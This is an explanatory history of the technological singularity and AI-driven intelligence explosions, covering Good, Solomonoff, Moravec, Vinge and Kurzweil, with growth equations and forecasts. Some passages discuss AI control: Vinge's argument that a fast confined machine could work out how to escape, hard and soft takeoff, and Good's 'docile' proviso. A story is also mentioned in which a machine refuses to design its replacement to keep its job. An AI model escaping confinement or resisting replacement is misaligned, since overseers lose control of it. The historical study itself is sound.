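# Artificial intelligence as the usual mechanism for a technological singularity

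## What a technological singularity is, and why it needs a mechanism

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technological change outruns human control or prediction. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Most accounts now begin with artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as using language, recognising images or writing programs. The definition does not require AI, however, and *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) also lists robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as technologies that might bring the transition about. The earliest known use of the word for the human future does not mention any particular machine.

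That use occurs in a long obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped to design early computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote it after von Neumann died in February 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. The remark takes up one sentence in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and character. Ulam doesn't say when the conversation took place or who chose the word. "Essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both men would have known the term, but Ulam doesn't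 indicate that they meant it technically.

*Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), published twenty months before von Neumann's death, gives a better idea of what worried him. He argued that industry had used greater speed to extend operations over more of the earth rather than to shorten them, because human reaction times and habits set most time scales. By the 1950s, the earth was running out of room for these larger operations. He expected very cheap nuclear energy, more automation, better communications and deliberate control of the climate in the decades up to 1980. He gave the weather at least as much attention as automation, and denied that the danger lay in any one invention.

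Von Neumann had thought about machines that build machines in another context, his work on self-reproducing automata, which he began in the late 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a paper on the neural networks behind chatbots, quotes this work. In it, he conjectured a critical size of "complication" below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that size, each machine can build a more complex one, and the process "can become explosive". This is close to the modern idea, but Ulam, who discusses the work on automata elsewhere in the memoir, does not connect it with the conversation. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that did most to spread the term, concluded that von Neumann was still thinking of "normal progress" rather than superhuman minds. The 1955 essay supports that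 reading.

### Three senses of the word

By the 2000s, writers were using "singularity" for several things. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three of them: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted, and an intelligence explosion. For each, he set out a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim."

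Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its strong form, the change follows smooth curves that let forecasters predict when future inventions will arrive. For decades, for example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Change was accelerating, since each doubling added more transistors than all the earlier ones together. But manufacturers could use the curve to plan years ahead, so there was no horizon beyond which prediction failed. Human engineers were also still in charge of designing each generation of chips, so there was no intelligence explosion.

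The idea of a horizon of prediction comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who argued that our models of the future stop working once minds greater than ours exist. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) includes a model in which this horizon could arrive without acceleration. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called it "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. As an invented example, if people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain two points a year, the machines score below everyone for 47 years. Within another five or six years they pass everyone, reaching the horizon without any change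 in their rate of improvement.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing more capable machines. Yudkowsky's account also covers people who improve their brains and then use them to design the next improvement. His strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. An intelligence explosion could still come in bursts, with a year of rapid gains, a stall and another burst, and anyone who had dated it from a smooth curve would then be wrong. Some things about it could also remain predictable. A weak chess player could not have predicted the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but could have made a sensible bet on who would win.

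The core claims are broadly compatible, but the strong ones contradict each other, as Yudkowsky pointed out. A forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has to deny both that such minds are unpredictable and that they would speed up progress. Yudkowsky also wrongly credited Vinge with coining the word "singularity". Ulam had used it in print in 1958, and Vinge quotes him.

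Three senses may be too few, since Sandberg counted nine in the literature. One of them, the "inflexion point", is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down. He thought that some of the nine might imply others, but that writers often conflated things that need not occur together. Of the three senses in Yudkowsky's list, only the intelligence explosion includes a cause, whereas accelerating change is a pattern that still needs explaining and a horizon concerns what observers can know.

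### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

In mathematics the word has a stricter meaning, and one equation is enough to show it. Let A stand for the level of technology, or of some capability, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends on how high it already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and r sets the strength of the feedback, so doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the possible cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When r = 0, A grows in a straight line, because past progress has no effect on present speed. When r = ½, A grows roughly as the square of time. When r = 1, it grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year. When r is greater than 1, the percentage itself rises as A rises. This is hyperbolic growth, in which A goes to infinity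 at a finite date that Ord writes as t*.

Take A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year.

| Years elapsed | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | infinite |

The last column comes from the solution A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), whose denominator reaches zero in year ten. With r = 1, every doubling takes just under seven years. With r = 2, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take ten years in total.

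An exponential curve has no such date. The point where it seems to turn sharply upward depends on the graph's axes. The date in the hyperbolic case is mathematically real but very sensitive to r. With the same starting values, the curve reaches infinity after twenty years if r = 1.5 and after a hundred if r = 1.1. Dating a singularity this way therefore requires knowing r more precisely than measurements of technological progress usually allow.

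No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before t*. In the r = 2 case, its predictions are already absurd by the twentieth doubling, from about half a million to about a million, which takes five minutes. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a quantity to actually become infinite, and Sandberg found few if any defenders of the idea.

Some economists have gone further and rejected explosive equations altogether because they reach infinity. Sandberg objected that a model can describe a process well for a while and then stop applying. Exponential growth, for example, fits the early spread of a population in a new habitat and fails once food runs short. The objection seems right, but it leaves open how long the fit lasts, which determines how much hyperbolic growth differs from exponential growth. If A levels off at 3, hyperbolic growth gets there in a little under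 seven years and exponential growth in eleven, a difference that would hardly deserve a special name. If A levels off at 1,000, hyperbolic growth gets there just before year ten, while exponential growth takes 69 years. In practice, disputes about whether a singularity is possible are therefore often about how high A can go.

### The feedback loop

A singularity in the sense of runaway growth requires the product of progress to strongly increase the rate of progress. With r = 1 there is some feedback, since a higher A brings larger yearly gains, but the percentage gain stays constant and no date is special. Sandberg's linear takeover needs no feedback loop, but it produces only a horizon, and people have to keep building better machines until it arrives.

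Ordinary technologies such as printing, microscopes and computers made later inventions easier. But discovery has also needed people, and neither their number nor the speed at which they think changes quickly. Von Neumann described much the same limit in 1955. Yudkowsky starts from this limit in arguing for an intelligence explosion. If intelligence is the source of technology, he argues, then a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, and progress can run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The greater intelligence might come from better brains, software copies of brains, or machines designed from scratch. The statistician I. J. Good made the case for machines in 1965, arguing that designing machines is itself an intellectual task.

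Recursive self-improvement is the AI version of this loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does more of the building. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, an AI system that writes some of its successor's code is already taking part. Zhang and colleagues reserve the strong form for systems that improve their own ability to improve, and they find no deployed system that convincingly does so. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish three terms: the singularity is the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism.

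Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and some researchers, such as François Chollet, emphasize how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how many it has. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Vinge divided it into a weak kind, a human-like mind running much faster, and a strong kind that differs in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might never arrive at a human insight. The loop does not strictly require AGI or superintelligence at the outset, since a system could be very good at AI research and poor at much else.

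Finally, each turn of a loop takes time, called the generation time. One turn might run from an AI model to the successor it helped to build. The generation time differs from the doubling time, because a single turn may improve a system by two per cent or by a factor of ten. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, an analysis of the loops by which AI could speed up its own development, finds the shortest delays in software, where a turn means training a new model, and the longest in chip production, where it means building new factories. Ord gives a range from seconds, for changes to the software wrapped around a model, to decades, for a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips. The smooth equation above leaves out these delays, which is why it can give a doubling in five minutes. In Ord's analysis, the generation time is decisive for how explosive a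 loop can become.

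## 1958 to 1985: the idea of machines that design better machines

The idea that machines could design better machines appeared within a year of Ulam's memoir of von Neumann, but independently of it. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) said that once a machine was good enough at design, people could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over every problem of science and technology and people no longer had to work. He thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

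Older works contain parts of this idea. Some writers trace the singularity back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician whose last book, published in 1795, argued that human progress has no fixed limit. But Condorcet expected science and education to improve people, and machines play no part in his account. John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) comes closer, since its thinking machines, under attack by aliens, create a successor made of pure energy. Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which Turing adds that we should feel "greatly humbled" even if we could still switch the machine off, but he does not mention machines designing machines there. Good's earliest reference for the explosion is a book review he published in 1951.

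Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build the first such machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and human forms took up only the last million. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would then cost many times as much, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only a few per cent more than that. Its makers could educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He assumed, without defending the assumption, that the time evolution took over a step is a fair guide to how hard engineers will find it.

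### Good's argument of 1965

Good's best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), credits it with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. Good needed only a few lines for it, which come to this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
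2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each gain makes the next gain easy enough for the process to continue. (Good does not state this premise.)
5. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step three is fairly secure. People designed the first machine, and it designs better than they do, so it should be able to improve on their work. However, Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, and large teams design computers. A machine could be better than any single engineer and still design worse computers than the whole industry does. Good might have answered that machines could link up and act as one, an advantage over human committees that he had described in 1962.

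Step four is more doubtful. Ord points out that Good's explosion implicitly requires the design step to be repeated, with each machine making the next. The gains also must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none reaches 120. This could happen if design problems get harder faster than the machines get better at solving them.

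Good had considered something like this in 1962. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no low ceiling, but in a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations of why people aren't cleverer, such as the limit on how large a head the body can carry. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. If there was a ceiling, Good suggested breeding human geniuses, who might find a way past it. He mentioned none of these doubts in his 1965 argument, where he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

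In 1962 the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. I. J. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought that twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. He had a better answer to a second objection, which came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

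Good's most famous claim is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is about whether people can rely on the machine, since a disobedient one could set off an intelligence explosion just as well. It is an odd safeguard, because people would be relying on the machine for advice on how to control it. Good did not explain how to make a machine docile, and he left out the proviso when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

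He nevertheless favoured building one, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

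### The machine Good had in mind

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, made of simple units, loosely similar to brain cells, that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. He estimated that the human cortex had about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, working in parallel to a degree that no existing computer approached. Electronic parts might run a million times faster than neurons, but he still thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel". To avoid wiring all the units together, he suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two nearby units would be connected if they used the same frequency, and better tuning would make the connection stronger.

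The machine would learn much as a child does, from an instructor who rewarded and corrected it. A connection would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger each time it helped activate a unit, and a small chance of becoming one step weaker if it went unused for a while. Good kept these chances small because a machine that changed too quickly would be useless. An ordinary computer would do the more formal work.

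Language was important to Good's plan because it would let the instructor teach the machine quickly and, later, let the machine teach the instructor. Good believed that the network could learn meanings from experience, so its designers would not have to solve all the problems of semantics first. He also argued that it should store meanings instead of exact wordings. If every proposition can be put in a hundred ways, one link between two propositions replaces ten thousand links between sentences. Neural networks that learn from examples became the leading approach to AI about half a century later, though they did not use the radios Good had proposed.

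By 1965 Good had replaced his guess of 1978 with a more cautious forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was. He was also sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, a rate that commercial processors first reached in 2000. These misses suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they aren't evidence about what such a machine would do once it existed. Good's argument contains no rates, so it is consistent with an explosion lasting a week or a century.

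### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College where AI began as a field, tried to supply the missing rates. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out what would happen if machines joined the research that makes computers cheaper. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that machines then take over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling, the machine researchers work twice as fast, so the second takes them one year, the third six months, and so on:

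2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The running total is 2 years, then 3, then 3½, and it always falls short of 4 by the length of the last term. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years.

Solomonoff's own equations include money. He let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when the community is still entirely human. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then:

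dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

According to the first equation, the community grows by the amount spent multiplied by what a dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. With human researchers alone, the cost of computing was halving about every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Once machines have doubled the community to c = 2, the cost halves every two years. Combining the equations gives:

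dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, c behaves much like the hyperbolic curve with r = 2 and reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. When R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then reach infinity after 4.62 years, compared with 11.11 years for a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years for a hundredth. Solving the equation exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth eventually comes from cheaper computing.

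To put dates on this, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain would cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines, costing $100 billion in total, would match the world's computer scientists. Forty years of halving costs would reduce that total about a thousandfold, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" around 2036. He did not expect a literal infinity, but he thought that a scientific community a hundred times the size of the human one was very likely. Its effect would be like giving people a century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, in one year.

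The calculation assumes that the machines have software able to do a scientist's job. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he estimated would take 1 to 50 years. Programs that could usefully work on improving themselves might take another five or ten. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

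The equations also make strong assumptions about labour, money and factories. They assume that twice as many researchers produce twice the progress, and that each halving of costs takes no more research than the one before. Ord notes that chip progress has in fact needed more and more labour. Solomonoff suspected that the equations instead understated progress. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could communicate far better than separate people can.

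Spending stays constant in the model, but actual chipmaking has required more and more capital. The model also omits factories, so every discovery lowers prices immediately. In Ord's series, the tenth doubling lasts about 34 hours, and somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in that time.

Solomonoff worried most about his assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He could see technologies that would sustain this for several more factors of ten, but beyond them he had "only a faith based on performance of the past". His equations also leave out the kind of growth that interested Good. In them, machines become cheaper and more numerous, but c could reach a million without any single machine being cleverer than a computer scientist.

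### Moravec's moving dates

Solomonoff's dates depended on a guess about the cost of brain-sized hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been working on that question since the early 1970s, when he was at Stanford trying to get computers to see. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a revision of a 1976 essay, he blamed much of the difficulty of AI on computers that were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow. He had said the same in *Intelligent Machines* (1977).

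He reached these figures in two ways. First, he estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second on a million-pixel image. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was slower by a factor of 1.6 million. He cut this to 100,000 because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of the picture. Second, he assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, and compared this with how fast the PDP-10 could change state, which again gave a factor of about a million.

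In Moravec's version, the feedback loop begins well before machines reach human level. Faster computers let researchers test competing methods by experiment, and the resulting programs, however clumsy, help build better ones. Once machines matched people, their owners could employ them as programmers and engineers to improve their own software and hardware, and each generation would be smarter and cheaper. Moravec expected machines that think as well as people in about ten years, and at the price of a pocket calculator fifteen years after that. These dates would be 1986 to 1988 and 2001 to 2003, counting from the two versions of the essay.

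Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed and compared AI with early aviation, in which a powerful enough engine got poor designs into the air and their builders then learned from flying them.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts for brain-equivalent hardware had changed:

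| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| End of the 1970s | No new figure | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | About 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1990s, for *Robot* | 100 trillion | About 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

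In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. The early dates proved wrong, and the lack of an Apollo project for AI does not fully explain the error, because the 1978 essay had put human equivalence within reach of a million-dollar budget. Part of the delay arose because Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose a hundredfold between 1974 and the 1990s, which adds about ten years at the rate he had seen transistor prices fall.

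The hardware forecast in *Mind Children* was much more accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech exceeded 10 trillion operations a second with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost a total of about $6 million. By 2017 a graphics processor costing less than $1,000 could match that speed, at least by the usual count of arithmetic operations. But human-level robots did not follow, because software had not kept pace with hardware. The 1978 essay had assumed it would, since large computers make programming easier.

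## 1983 to 2005: artificial intelligence as one route among several

Vernor Vinge relied on Moravec's hardware forecasts, but he did not think faster computers had to lead to AI. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), researchers increase a chimpanzee's intelligence to the human level. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a 900-word opinion piece about the idea in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

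In the central passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces under *Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed that this prospect already haunted science-fiction writers. To set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, he said, they had to include a nuclear war that slowed progress. Novelists' trouble in imagining superhuman minds is weak evidence that such minds are coming, and ten years later Vinge looked for stronger evidence in computer hardware.

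### Superhuman intelligence as the defining cause

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and supported this with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection tests a new behaviour through animals' survival, while people can test it in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such mental experiments at much higher speeds would outpace people in the same way and could use the advantage to create better minds in even less time. In a 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, he added that the "creative impetus" would no longer come from people, so its results would be in some sense unknowable.

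Vinge expected that without greater-than-human intelligence, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cited Gunther Stent, a biologist who had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a golden age, but who accepted that transhuman intelligence would upset this forecast. By Vinge's definition, gene therapy could bring about a singularity if it produced people far cleverer than anyone now alive, but not if it only ended all disease, however much that changed human life.

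Other writers used the word more broadly. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), a character describes the singularity as a time when change becomes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people, without mentioning smarter minds. J. Storrs Hall and others have applied the word to molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects molecule by molecule, which K. Eric Drexler had popularised in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler's central machine was the assembler, which could build almost anything, including another assembler. If an assembler took a day to copy itself, and every copy did the same, there would be about a billion assemblers after a month. Production would grow enormously, but engineers thinking at human speed would still have to produce the designs. This is close to the glut that Vinge had in mind. Drexler also expected superhuman machines.

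The economist Robin Hanson has used the word "singularity" for a future economy of uploaded minds, which he described at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). An uploaded mind, or whole brain emulation, is a detailed software copy of a particular brain. The copy would be no more intelligent than the original, but running it a thousand times faster would make it superhuman in the weaker of Vinge's two senses.

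Vinge's definition limits the causes of a singularity to ways of making better minds, before any evidence is considered. An engineered pandemic could also take human affairs beyond control or prediction, but Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, treated disasters of that kind as possible obstacles to a singularity. Among the remaining routes, AI starts with an advantage because many of its researchers set out to make minds, whereas genetic engineering and nanotechnology have many other uses.

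### Vinge's four routes

In the 1993 essay, Vinge named four ways in which people might create greater-than-human intelligence, and he counted the variety as one more reason to expect it:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
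- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

He observed that most of the controversy about intelligent computers was over whether a machine could equal a person. If one could, he had little doubt that people could build a better machine shortly afterwards, though he gave no separate argument for this. He expected the software to need many false starts, so he thought AI would probably arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

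Nobody knew when computer hardware would match the human brain. Vinge described a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants thought it would take ten to forty years. A minority believed that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, closing a gap of that size would take 66 years. Vinge thought that in this case the gap might never close, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s.

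Vinge thought networks were advancing fastest of the four routes, and he wrote that the internet might bring about the singularity first. His example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed that without the help administrators got from its "group mind", computer systems would already have broken down under their own complexity. But a group that solves more problems than any of its members could is not obviously a new kind of mind, since by that standard large companies are superhuman too. Vinge came close to accepting this in 2005, when he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

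Close interfaces between people and computers might also lead to superhuman intelligence so gradually that no one could say when it was reached. Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. He also held that every improvement in people's access to information raises their intelligence in some sense. The printing press did this, but he did not regard it as a singularity and thought the rise of humans among the animals was a closer comparison.

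Vinge said least about biology. The essay has one sentence on improving the natural intellect and some later proposals for joining living tissue to electronics, but nothing on how drugs or genes might make people smarter. Biology was also the only route he did not at first tie to computer hardware. In a 2013 reprint, he added that it depended on hardware too, though indirectly.

That dependence matters because Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the previous thirty, so Vinge gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no calculation for either date. Before the event, he expected automation to replace increasingly high-level work and radical ideas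 to become commonplace ever faster. He thought it would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only "tweaking some parameters".

By 2005 he had added a further possibility, very large numbers of small computers working together. He was also more explicit about how the forecast might fail. The most that software can achieve might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that making computers a million times faster would add only twice as much to what software could do as making them a thousand times faster. Large software projects would then fail, and software would be too poor to help design new hardware. He concluded that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future.

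Vinge listed the four routes as roughly equal, but he noted in 1993 that people who talked about creating superhuman beings were usually imagining an AI project. He also focused on AI when he had to be brief. In a 1995 interview, reproduced in part by Elon University, he called his claim "very narrow" and said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to machines that are smarter. Broderick (2012) observed that for Vinge, Iain M. Banks, Charles Stross and other science-fiction writers, the singularity "usually begins with artificial intelligence".

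### The case for amplifying human intelligence

Vinge wanted researchers to pay more attention to intelligence amplification, by which he meant mainly networks and interfaces. He did not want AI research to lose money or attention, and he expected each field to help the other. His main argument was that amplification is probably much easier than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to one should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building it from nothing. Ordinary commercial work was also already amplifying intelligence, though most of the people doing it did not think of it that way.

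He proposed projects that a computer science department could start in 1993. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a person and a program, to test whether the pair played better than either alone. Programmers could design software that took guidance from its users as well as giving it, and artists could work with programs that generated images. He also wanted portable devices that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, and correctly predicted that commercial demand would fund them.

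Direct links to the brain were harder. Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would need to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel without taking over an existing one would be harder still, since an adult brain has no place to connect it. He suggested implanting the electrodes in animal embryos, so that the brain could grow around them, and did not expect useful results for years.

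Vinge had hoped that amplification would also prove safer. He did not believe that governments could stop the development of superhuman machines, because the economic and military advantages of automation were too great for everyone to give up. He also did not accept Drexler's proposal to confine such machines and examine their results before using them. A confined machine that thinks a million times faster than the people overseeing it has a year to work out how to escape for every 32 seconds that pass outside. Built-in rules might work, but Vinge thought that a machine with strict enough rules would be less capable, and that competitors would build unrestricted ones.

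By the end of the 1993 essay, Vinge was no longer confident that amplified humans were a better prospect than artificial intelligence. He wrote that a few enhanced people could become a "rather sinister elite", and that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, while a mind designed from scratch might lack that history and be more benign. He was sure only that amplification would give people more options.

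He returned to the problem in 2005 and distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He saw reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one. Amplification might not slow events, but it could help researchers keep up with them, and networks could let very large numbers of people give advice. He still took the objection from human evolution seriously. To reduce the danger, he recommended encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible.

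### Kurzweil's three technologies

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that the singularity would result from several interacting technological revolutions, rather than from the growth of computing alone. In his view, these revolutions shared an underlying pattern in which each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves slowly, then quickly, and then reaches its limit. Another method then replaces it, so overall growth continues.

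Kurzweil's best example was computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century machines, which used five successive methods, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He therefore believed that the growth would continue after Moore's law ended, which he expected by 2019. He supported this with an equation in which computing helps to produce the knowledge for building better computers.

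Kurzweil also claimed that technological progress as a whole was doubling its speed every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000. The larger figure comes from applying the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. A more serious problem is that progress as a whole, unlike computing speed, has no unit. He measured it by the time between major changes of method, which depends on what a historian counts as a major change.

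Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, set out the three revolutions that he had described at length in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

| Revolution | What he expected from it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Control over genes, the near-elimination of disease and much longer lives | Full effects by 2020 |
| Nanotechnology | Products, bodies and brains rebuilt molecule by molecule | Main breakthroughs around 2025 |
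| Robotics, by which he meant chiefly AI | Machines that match and then exceed human thought | 2029 |

Kurzweil considered AI more profound than genetics or nanotechnology. He estimated that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second and all human brains together about 10^26, and he thought that genetics could repair the brain but would not raise either figure much. He saw no such limit for machines, which could also copy what they learned. He had spent years training one research computer to recognise speech, after which any other computer could load the result in seconds, whereas a person cannot download another person's knowledge of French. He thought that people could at least try to manage nanotechnology, because it was powerful without necessarily being intelligent, but that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled".

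Even so, in his account AI depended on nanotechnology. He thought a superhuman AI could solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could supply the hardware for AI and the means to study the brain. He expected nanotechnology to arrive a few years earlier. Robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close up, and engineers would then copy the brain's methods in software.

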